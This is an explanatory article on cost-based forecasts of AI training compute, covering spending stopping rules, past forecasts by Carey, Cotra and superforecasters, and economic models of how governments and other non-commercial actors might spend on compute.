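# Why cost-based forecasts of AI scaling can fail for states, militaries and other actors not seeking profit

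## How compute forecasts decide when spending stops

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and a training run is one such job from start to finish. Researchers compare runs by their total FLOP. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A frontier training run uses about as much compute as any model to date. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

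Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so forecasts of AI capability often rest on a forecast of compute. That in turn rests on a simple identity:

training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

Suppose an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs $2. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run might keep it busy 40% of the time. One dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at roughly $500 million, which at this price buys 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

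According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed trend. If a developer froze its budget, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of about 17 months. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from rising spending, so a forecaster has to decide when people will stop being willing to spend more.

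A forecast's stopping rule is the condition under which spending stops growing, though spending need not fall to zero. Some forecasts count the purchase price of a whole computing cluster rather than the cost of a single run, which matters for the large sums below. The cluster's price is far higher because the cluster does many jobs over several years.

### Four stopping rules

In the table, S is yearly spending, R is the revenue it eventually brings in, discounted to today, and h is the lowest acceptable ratio of R to S. Y is GDP, s is a fixed share of GDP, F is the spender's own funds, and B is the most the spender can borrow.

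| Rule | Spending stops rising when | Does it depend on profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | dR/dS = 1: another dollar brings back only a dollar | Yes |
| Staged investment | R/S < h: the last stage earned too little | Yes, if revenue is the test |
| Share of GDP | S = s × Y | No |
| Lenders' refusal | S = F + B | Only through the prospect of repayment |

The marginal-return rule is the textbook one. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, worked it out for a company that sells the output of a language model. The company chooses the model's size n (its number of adjustable parameters), the amount of training text d, and the amount of output t that it sells at price p. Text and output both come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Profit is

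profit = p × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

where 6nd is the number of operations needed for training, 2nt the number needed to serve customers, and E is FLOP per dollar. A better model commands a higher price, and the company scales up until the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost. The crux is how quickly customers' willingness to pay flattens as quality improves. If the price they will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, which Hao and Merrill take as a weak default, their upper bound on profitable growth is 4.11 times a year. If price rises in proportion to quality, the bound is 7.59. They compare both numbers with the observed fivefold growth and conclude that developers are scaling faster than profit justifies under the default, though not under the more generous assumption.

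That comparison mixes units, because the bounds apply to training cost in dollars (the 6nd/E in the formula) and the fivefold growth is in FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for growth in dollar costs is 3.5, below even the default bound of 4.11. So the model doesn't clearly show that companies have passed the point where the profit motive would stop them. It doesn't show that they are short of it either, since its results are upper bounds and it assumes a monopolist with no rivals to outspend.

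Staged investment replaces the calculation with trial and error. The spender builds something, sees what it earns and then decides whether to take the next, larger step. Revenue is the usual test, but the procedure doesn't require it. An air force, for example, could fund the next stage because the last system passed a field trial.

Several earlier forecasts of AI spending capped it at a share of GDP, which requires no estimate of returns. For a government, the corresponding limit is its fiscal ceiling, the largest share of GDP that it can or will give to one project in a year. The main difficulty is choosing that share.

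Lenders need to expect repayment, but not necessarily from the borrower. An unprofitable project can meet this requirement if a solvent party, such as a supplier or a national treasury, guarantees the loan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that the requirement isn't currently limiting the leading companies.

Not all compute forecasts assume profit-seeking. Some are based on technical and supply limits, which apply to governments as much as to companies. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030, given limits on electric power, chip manufacturing and training data, and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. They arrived at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power most likely to be the first limit reached, and explicitly left aside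 whether anyone would pay for such a run. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that yearly growth in global AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

Other forecasts take their stopping rule from someone else's projection. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast therefore also depends on whatever OpenAI's planners believed about revenue. The slowdown delays the arrival of AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, assuming that AI research can't speed up without more compute.

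Profit also enters some forecasts indirectly. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), past trends continue to a $200 billion cluster in 2030, after which shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year. The stated reason for expecting the trend to last until 2030, though, is that revenue has been growing at a similar pace. In the low scenario, the figure is $30 billion because investors hold back after disappointing progress. In the high scenario, it is $1 trillion because they expect trillions in revenue within a decade. All three scenarios describe private investors, so none fits a government that gives little weight to revenue.

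### A planner in place of a firm

The best-known model without a profit-seeking investor is GATE, which Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) sets out. It simulates the world economy as AI takes over a growing share of work. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker with control over the whole economy, divides each year's output between consumption and several kinds of investment: computing hardware, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner's goal is to make the following sum over all future time as large as possible:

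∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] / (1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β measures impatience, g is the growth rate of the labor force, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner moves output from consumption into AI as long as this raises the total, and stops when another dollar would benefit households as much if consumed now as if invested.

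*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025, beyond which more spending would not be worthwhile, at $25 trillion. That is about 24% of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn something like $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do the work behind most of it. Even enormous sums therefore pay off if they bring full automation sooner.

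Potlogea and Ho tried to make the figure more realistic. They first had the planner undervalue research by a factor of ten, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries, but this barely changed the 2025 figure. They then added even odds that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, which cut investment to around 15% of world output, still far above anything observed. They list other possible explanations, such as fear of regulation or heavy taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work, and concede that they can't identify the main cause. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence that GATE predicts actual spending poorly.

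In a review that Epoch AI published alongside the model, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE but noted that its planner differs from a market and that the paper does not present it as a model of one. Companies do not collect the benefits that spill over from their research or pay for the dangers it may create. Golub added that, research spillovers aside, a sufficiently complete set of markets would reach the planner's solution. Real markets do not necessarily underinvest, since firms in a winner-take-most market may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits.

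GATE's planner optimizes only for household consumption. The model includes no rival countries and assigns no value to being first, so its $25 trillion figure doesn't estimate what a government concerned with security would spend. The figure does show that, at least in the model, removing the profit motive can enormously raise the level at which spending stops.

### Why bigger projects wait longer

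Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the most detailed case for staged investment in September 2025. They argued that returns to scaling are so uncertain that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Increases of about tenfold are easier to sell because investors can look at the results of each one and reconsider.

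Looking at the results takes time, and more of it as projects grow. The wait is the lead time, from planning an investment to using what it buys. Edelman and Ho estimated it from whatever is hardest to obtain at each scale:

| Investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
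| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these figures they drew a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They then applied it to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

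The five-year delay is longer than the rule of thumb of one year per tenfold increase would suggest. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, which would add less than two years if the delay counted only once. The rest accumulates because each stage has to wait for the one before it, so the total is sensitive to how the delays are added up. The yearly figure is also uncertain. Near the end of their essay, Edelman and Ho use eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and say it might be four months.

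Spending since then has not slowed. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. By November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the yearly growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected "soon" is not yet visible in these companies' budgets, though this doesn't refute the argument, since the effects it describes are strongest at larger scales.

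As an exception, they wrote that with enough political will, massive upfront spending could shorten the timeline, for instance through an "AI Manhattan Project". A government could order the next stage before the last one has earned any revenue, and it could pay for power plants, data centers and chip factories in parallel, at the risk of wasting some of them. Private companies can also build quickly. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years.

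A state that ignores returns need not wait for evidence of them, but it still faces most of the construction delay. By Edelman and Ho's estimate, a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years, whoever orders it. Sevilla and colleagues similarly thought that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead.

### When the next cluster needs a commercial success

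Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forecast is the clearest case where the point at which spending stops depends on revenue. Nesov estimated that the raw computing power of a frontier training system would grow about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year, between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and one due in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Part of that growth comes from better chips and the rest from budgets that grow about 2.35 times a year. At that pace, the training system of 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. The system of 2030 would cost $770 billion, which probably can't happen unless AI has become far more useful by then.

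In Nesov's forecast, if AI has not delivered a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding stops growing and compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training systems might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov later moved that date to around 2045, to allow for AI companies slowly getting richer even without a breakthrough.

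This is a conditional forecast, and Nesov did not particularly expect the condition to hold. Anthropic's annualized revenue has since grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion five months later, according to Epoch AI's financing study. It is still unclear whether such growth can fund a single $770 billion system. The forecast has spending stop in 2029 because investors need a commercial result. A government that wanted the 2030 system for its own reasons could buy it without such a result, if it could afford the price and find the chips.

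### Spenders with other goals

A non-commercial actor is a spender whose main goal is something other than financial return. Governments and armed forces are the obvious examples, but the definition depends on the spender's goal rather than on who owns the organization. A state investment fund that demands market returns is therefore commercial, while a founder who controls a company and wants above all to make history may not be. Three motives are common among non-commercial actors, and each implies a different point at which spending stops.

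An actor seeking security wants to avoid falling behind an adversary, or to be able to defend against one, so the value of compute to it depends on how much the adversary has. A military might aim to have at least as much compute as its main rival, and would then keep buying for as long as the rival does, regardless of revenue. If both sides do this, spending grows until one of them runs out of money, chips or political support. A military that only needs enough compute for a particular task, such as analyzing satellite images, will stop much sooner.

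A government seeking independence wants to avoid relying on foreigners for something important. This is the usual reason for sovereign AI, meaning AI computing or models that a government funds or controls for this purpose. Such a government wants enough capacity to meet specific needs, for example to keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Once domestic systems can meet those needs, it has less reason to build more, even if a larger system would pay for itself. It could therefore stop expanding well below the point where a profit-seeking company would.

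Leaders gain prestige from visible firsts and high rankings. A leader who wants the world's largest data center has reason to overpay and hurry, but the prestige comes when it is announced or opened. The motive then fades unless a rival takes the record, and it gives the leader little reason to pay for the operators and replacement chips that keep the data center useful.

Programs mix these motives with each other and with hopes of economic growth, and officials have an incentive to cite whichever one is most likely to win them funding. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the stated motive when spending will stop. Forecasters can learn more from what the spender does when a project earns nothing, when a rival pulls ahead, or when the original target has been met.

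## How earlier spending limits compared with what happened

Between 2018 and 2022, several forecasters estimated how much anyone would pay to train an AI system and when spending would reach that limit. Some have since changed their minds, but their forecasts are still useful as tests because each combined a growth rate, a ceiling and an assumption about who would pay, any of which could turn out wrong.

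Most of the earlier spending limits concern the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on the run that produced Grok 4, its 2025 model, based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 each. A second calculation, from chip depreciation and electricity prices, gives the same figure, though both rely on xAI's vague public statements about how much compute it used. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The highest estimate is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Some recent runs may have cost more, since the data cover only a subset of models.

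### Two limits on a very fast trend

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2012. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford to sustain that growth.

At that pace, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Compute was also getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, depending on which historical trend one trusts. If T is that number of years, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every

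1 / (1/0.97 − 1/T) years

which comes to between 1.05 and 1.3 years. Carey's own range is 1.1 to 1.4 years, because of a slip in a footnote that subtracts 1/T from 0.97 instead of from 1/0.97.

The starting point was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself to play Go. Carey put its computing cost at about $10 million, including the experiments that preceded the main run, and then set two limits:

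- **A private company** could spend $20 billion, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. Getting there from $10 million takes 3.3 tenfold increases, or about 3.5 to 4.5 years, so costs would reach the limit in 2022 or early 2023.
- **The US government** could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, a share that Carey took from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. This takes 4.3 tenfold increases, or 5 to 6 years, so costs would reach the limit in 2023 or 2024.

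Correcting the error moves these dates three to six months earlier. Carey described the limits as upper bounds, since the trend could end earlier if AI research proved less useful than expected. Even specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would continue for another five years, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

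Four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended almost the same trend for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They priced compute at Google's cloud rates and calculated that, on this trend, the largest training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper compute would delay the last date by less than a year, to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

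Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, and thought it might already have broken. They were right, as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They didn't expect anyone to spend the US GDP on a model, and by June 2026 the most expensive known run had cost about 0.002% of US GDP.

Growth in training compute slowed before anyone reached a spending limit. It fell from more than tenfold a year to the fivefold that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, while costs were still far below Carey's $20 billion. Fivefold growth was enough to keep compute at the center of AI progress. Lohn and Musser had advised policymakers to focus on attracting talented researchers rather than just outspending rivals on compute, partly because they expected scaling to reach its limits soon.

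### A billion dollars or 35 million

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy. Cotra projected that spending on the most expensive training run would double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years until around 2040. Eventually it would reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and from then on grow only as fast as that economy.

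Cotra based the middle part of the forecast, which set the pace of spending, on the finances of technology companies. The largest ones held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as high, and could perhaps borrow 10–50% of their market value. Cotra concluded that by 2040 a company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to train transformative AI, of which about $100 billion might pay for the final run's compute. Cotra based the 1% cap on two government projects, the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

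Grok 4 cost $490 million, about half of what Cotra expected for 2025 and more than the $300 million in Cotra's conservative forecast. This is quite accurate for a five-year forecast of something that was growing several-fold a year. In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 looked somewhat less likely after a fall in technology stocks.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, produced much lower spending forecasts. Hadshar compared them with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Each relevant question drew estimates from 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double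 every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's model.

If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025, 25 years early. Hadshar pointed out that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run was already above the $35 million forecast for 2024.

Many of the forecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and one team noted that AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, had cost about as much as PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model. AlphaGo Zero probably led some forecasters to guess too high and others too low. It was so expensive for its time that extrapolating from it, as Carey did, gave results that were far too high. Its high cost also made it seem that costs had stopped rising afterward,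 when language models were still catching up.

Some teams also discussed who would pay and why, and they cited non-commercial motives as reasons for spending both to collapse and to soar. One team used Carey's calculation, an upper bound on an extreme trend, to argue for a low forecast in which spending would stop soon. Another suggested that researchers had been spending for status and that companies would soon end this. Forecasters who saw reasons for spending to rise mentioned a national or international megaproject and competition between the United States and China.

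Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the assumed path of spending. Putting the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth accounted for more of this delay than any other input Hadshar could compare.

### How fast spending really grew

Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), compares estimates of yearly growth in companies' "willingness to spend". It grew by a factor of 1.4 a year in Cotra's model, 1.6 in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor, and 1.7 in Epoch AI's data. Alexander concluded that both forecasters had come close on spending. Their main mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms, which had made training about three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

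The agreement on spending is partly a coincidence. Cotra's figure of 1.4 times a year, or doubling every two years, was a forecast for the period after 2025. Cotra expected spending to grow fourfold a year up to 2025.

The observed 1.7 is also most likely the growth rate of the number of chips, not of dollars spent. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute, it found that the number of chips in a run had grown 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. The product is about 3.6, which matches the total for physical compute in Alexander's review. Developers pay for both more chips and longer runs, so if the price of a chip-hour stays the same, the cost of a run grows by 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.6 times a year. This is close to the 2.4 times a year since 2016 that Epoch AI found when it estimated costs directly.

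The table converts all the forecasts to the same unit.

| Path | Yearly growth in the cost of the largest run |
|---|---|
| Trend in Lohn and Musser | 8–12 times |
| Trend in Carey | 5–8 times |
| Cotra, up to 2025 | 4 times |
| Davidson | 1.6 times |
| Cotra, after 2025 | 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 1.09 times |
| Observed since 2016 | 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI's current estimate | 3.5 times |

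The last two rows differ because they cover different periods and models, and the higher growth rate is hard to reconcile with the latest data. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, someone should have completed a run costing about $1.7 billion by mid-2026, a year after Grok 4, but none appears in Epoch AI's estimates. Developers may be disclosing too little for anyone to detect such a run, or they may be spending more of their money on other uses of compute.

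### One run is a small part of the budget

There is good evidence that the final training run is only a small part of what developers spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that the company never released. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of this spending, respectively.

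Whether Carey's private limit has failed therefore depends on the comparison. No known training run has cost anywhere near the $20 billion limit. But OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, two and a half times the limit, though part of that pays for serving customers. Carey had taken the 2017 research budgets of two large companies as the most any company could spend on an experiment. Those budgets could grow, and a newer company could raise money from investors who expected large returns, both of which Cotra's path allowed for.

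The spending limits proposed for governments also confuse the cost of a whole program with the cost of a single run. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were whole programs, with laboratories, factories, staff and failed attempts, yet Carey and Cotra both used them to set a limit on the cost of one experiment or training run. If a final run takes a tenth of a program's research compute, as at OpenAI, a run costing 1% of GDP implies a program costing 10% of GDP, not counting salaries. A program limited to 1% of GDP could spend only about 0.1% of GDP on its final run, or $30 billion at today's US GDP. A government that copied proven methods could spend a larger share on the final run.

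The size of the historical precedents was also uncertain. Carey put spending on Apollo at about 0.5% of GDP a year, while Lohn and Musser put it at 2.2%. A later section resolves this disagreement.

### Why the forecasts missed, and whether states had anything to do with it

Carey's dates and those of Lohn and Musser were wrong mainly because the growth trend they extrapolated was about to slow down, as they suspected it might. The superforecasters, by contrast, assumed growth that was too slow. Carey's private limit was also too low as an estimate of what a company could spend on AI compute in a year. The 1% ceiling for governments has not been tested, because the most expensive known training run would have to cost about 600 times as much to reach it.

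Carey was also wrong, in a limited sense, about who could pay for the largest experiments. In that calculation, only a government could still have afforded them in 2023, but companies continued to pay for them.

Commercial success helps explain why spending passed earlier limits. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. A forecaster who perfectly applied a profit-based stopping rule to revenue estimates like these would still have expected spending to stop too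 early.

Other evaluations of AI forecasts found errors in both directions. Epoch AI evaluated a survey in which the median forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were mostly close to the results, with one large underestimate on a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario of very rapid AI development, a figure they later raised to about 75%. These evaluations cover forecasts of what AI can do, so they are only indirect evidence about how much people will spend on it.

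Private developers built AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4, so no government caused these misses by continuing to spend after companies had stopped. Some of the early spending may still have had non-commercial aims. A program that plays Go earns almost nothing directly, and Cotra observed in 2020 that companies would fund runs costing a few hundred million dollars because of promising research results, even with little revenue.

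This is weak evidence about what governments will do, because training runs have so far been cheap enough for companies to afford. That could change fairly soon. If the most expensive run now costs $500 million and costs grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, a single run will cost $20 billion in 2029 or 2030 and 1% of US GDP between 2031 and 2033. A program that costs ten times as much as its final run would reach 1% of GDP sooner, around 2030.

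## What economic theory predicts when profit is not the goal

Governments that want AI for security or prestige have other uses for their money, so most of them will stop raising their spending at some point. Simple economic models show how much more than a company they might spend, and why some would spend less.

Let S be an actor's spending on compute, and suppose the benefit is worth V × S^a. V measures how much the actor values the result. The exponent a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how well returns hold up as spending grows. The actor chooses S to make

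V × S^a − S

as large as possible. One more dollar adds aV × S^(a−1) to the benefit, an amount that shrinks as S grows because a is less than 1. The actor stops when this extra benefit has fallen to one dollar. Setting aV × S^(a−1) = 1 and solving for S gives

S* = (aV)^(1/(1−a))

Suppose a company that spends S on AI earns revenue of V × S^a, with a between 0 and 1. By the marginal-return rule, its profit is highest at the spending level S*, where one more dollar of spending brings in one more dollar of revenue. If security or prestige makes the same result worth m times as much to a government, mV replaces V and S* rises by a factor of m^(1/(1−a)).

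| a | Extra benefit from doubling S | Change in S* if m = 3 | Change in S* if m = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 3.4 times as high | 70% lower |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9 times as high | 89% lower |
| 0.8 | 74% | 243 times as high | 99.6% lower |

In every row, the government still stops, but later than a company would. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, a government with m = 3 would reach its limit 1 to 1.4 years after a company if a = 0.1, and 1.8 to 2.5 years after if a = 0.5. In the last row, the formula gives a spending level so high that the fiscal ceiling would almost certainly stop the government first.

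The result therefore depends on *a* at least as much as on the government's motives. Hao and Merrill's growth limit for a profit-seeking developer was sensitive to a similar assumption. The formula also assumes that returns diminish smoothly. If AI became far more valuable above some threshold, an actor might rationally keep spending through a long period of poor returns to reach it.

By this formula, a national AI program could be profitable overall and still have spent well past the point where a company would stop, so an overall profit does not rule out non-commercial spending. At the government's stopping point, the last dollar brings in only 1/m dollars of revenue, or 33 cents if m is 3. The project's total revenue per dollar spent is 1/(am). With m still at 3, that is $3.33 if a is 0.1 and 67 cents if a is 0.5.

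### Why the motive changes the stopping point

Multiplying V by m assumes that the extra motive makes every additional dollar more valuable, but some motives add only a fixed benefit. For example, a government might want an AI program mainly to have a voice in international negotiations. If a program of any size will do, this benefit can be a reason to start one but not to make it bigger.

Independence often has a similar effect above a minimum size. Suppose V is 2 and a is 0.5, so a company would spend 1 and earn a profit of 1, in whatever units. If the smallest adequate domestic system costs 4, it brings in revenue of 4 and no profit. A government that values independence at more than 1 will give up the profit and build it. It will build the same system whether it values independence at 2 or at 200. If an adequate system costs only 0.5 and the government doesn't care about revenue, it will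 spend half as much as a company would.

Prestige can make m large temporarily. If a is 0.5, a government with m = 3 that reaches its visible goal and then values AI no more than a company does would want to cut its yearly spending to a ninth of its previous level. Security also depends on a rival's compute, so modelling it requires two spenders.

A government's m can also be below 1. A ministry may count only the benefits to its own citizens, while a company can sell its models worldwide. Taxes tend to cost an economy more than the money they raise, because they discourage work and investment. If each dollar of public spending costs the country $1.30, a government that values AI exactly as much as a company does will spend 41% less when a is 0.5. Officials who expect blame for a failed project but little credit for a successful one also have a reason to spend less.

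### When someone else covers the losses

An actor may also spend more because it expects someone else to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation a soft budget constraint. He developed the idea to explain why socialist state firms kept operating and investing while losing money.

*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) argues that a firm's budget constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, pays the difference between what the firm spends and what it earns. The help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy loans. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint, so the firm's behavior can change before any help arrives. Firms with soft constraints also respond less to prices. If a shortage doubled the price of chips, for example, it would deter these firms less than it would deter other buyers.

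A small extension of the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI project has an even chance of failing completely, and its managers think there is an 80% chance that the government would then cover its costs. For each dollar the project spends, the developer pays the full dollar if the project succeeds and an average of 20 cents if it fails. The expected cost is

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.60

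If a developer pays only 60 cents for each dollar it spends, the effect is the same as multiplying V by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The developer then spends 1.8 times as much if a is 0.1 and 2.8 times as much if a is 0.5. This can happen even if the developer is a company that seeks only profit, whereas a state ministry with a fixed appropriation and no prospect of more has a hard budget constraint.

Economists have disagreed about both the effects and the causes of soft budget constraints. Kornai argued that these constraints led firms to demand ever more inputs, causing the chronic shortages of socialist economies. Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon*, objected that this argument requires different pricing rules for firms that sell inputs and firms that buy them, which makes no sense when every firm does both. Bajt attributed firms' apparently unlimited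 demand to uncertain deliveries. Because this criticism concerns shortages, it does not refute the simpler claim that firms take more risks when they expect a rescue.

Kornai attributed the rescues to paternalism, the reluctance of officials to let the firms under them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* puts more weight on the planning system. Planners allocated goods by balancing the quantity of each product against its planned uses, so they could not let a firm close merely because it lost money. To predict rescues outside socialist economies, a forecaster who accepts Kornai's explanation should look for close ties between officials and a developer. One who accepts the planning explanation should mainly ask whether hospitals, banks or armed forces depend on the developer's systems and could not replace them quickly.

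### Officials who want bigger budgets

William Niskanen, an American economist who had worked on defense, assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that the head of a government bureau tries to maximize its total budget. Salary, power and reputation all tend to rise with the budget, as does the ability to do good, so even a public-spirited official may want a larger one. The bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a whole budget, to accept or reject, rather than selling its output by the unit.

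In Niskanen's numerical example, the value of an extra unit of output starts at 200 and falls by 1 with each unit. The average cost starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with each unit. A monopoly produces 50 units and a competitive industry produces 100. The bureau produces about 167, where the program's total value and total cost are both 19,444. At that point, one more unit costs 158 and is worth only 33. The bureau pays for such units with the surplus from earlier ones, which were worth far more than they cost.

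The same rule can be put in terms of S and V. If the legislature values the program at V × S^a, the bureau expands until V × S^a = S, which happens at

S = V^(1/(1−a))

This is (1/a)^(1/(1−a)) times the company's S*, or 4 times as much if a is 0.5 and 13 times as much if a is 0.1. The bureau overshoots by more when returns diminish quickly, because the early dollars then leave a larger surplus to spend. The excess comes entirely from the way the legislature buys AI, since the calculation assumes that it values AI no more than a company would and gives no weight to security or prestige.

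When costs fall, as they keep doing for compute, a bureau in Niskanen's model at first increases its output up to twice as fast as a competitive industry would. Eventually, another unit of output would be worth nothing to the legislature. Further savings then change neither the bureau's output nor its budget, and the bureau absorbs them as "fat". At that point, cheaper chips would increase waste without increasing compute. Niskanen expected bureaus to promote demand for their services by citing public "need" or military "requirement", with support from their suppliers.

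The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) describes how Niskanen became troubled that, in the most common case, his model implied bureaus that produced too much but wasted nothing. In 1975 he revised its assumption about officials' goals, drawing on a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, who argued that officials may value spare money they can use freely more than a larger program.

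Miller and Moe (1983) made a more damaging objection in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. In Niskanen's model, the legislature reveals the most it would pay for any level of output and then lets the bureau choose. It doesn't try to get a good deal, even though real legislatures make the final decision on budgets. Niskanen defended this by arguing that committees whose members favor a bureau can present the full legislature with a single proposal. Miller and Moe replied that studies of budgeting had found that appropriations committees were rather frugal. When they modeled bargaining between a bureau and a committee, a budget-maximizing bureau did not necessarily end up too large. The outcome depended mainly on how the legislature organized itself and oversaw the bureau.

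*Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) tested two sets of predictions from Niskanen's theory, about how demand for public services and demand for public employees respond to cost, and found that existing research supported neither.

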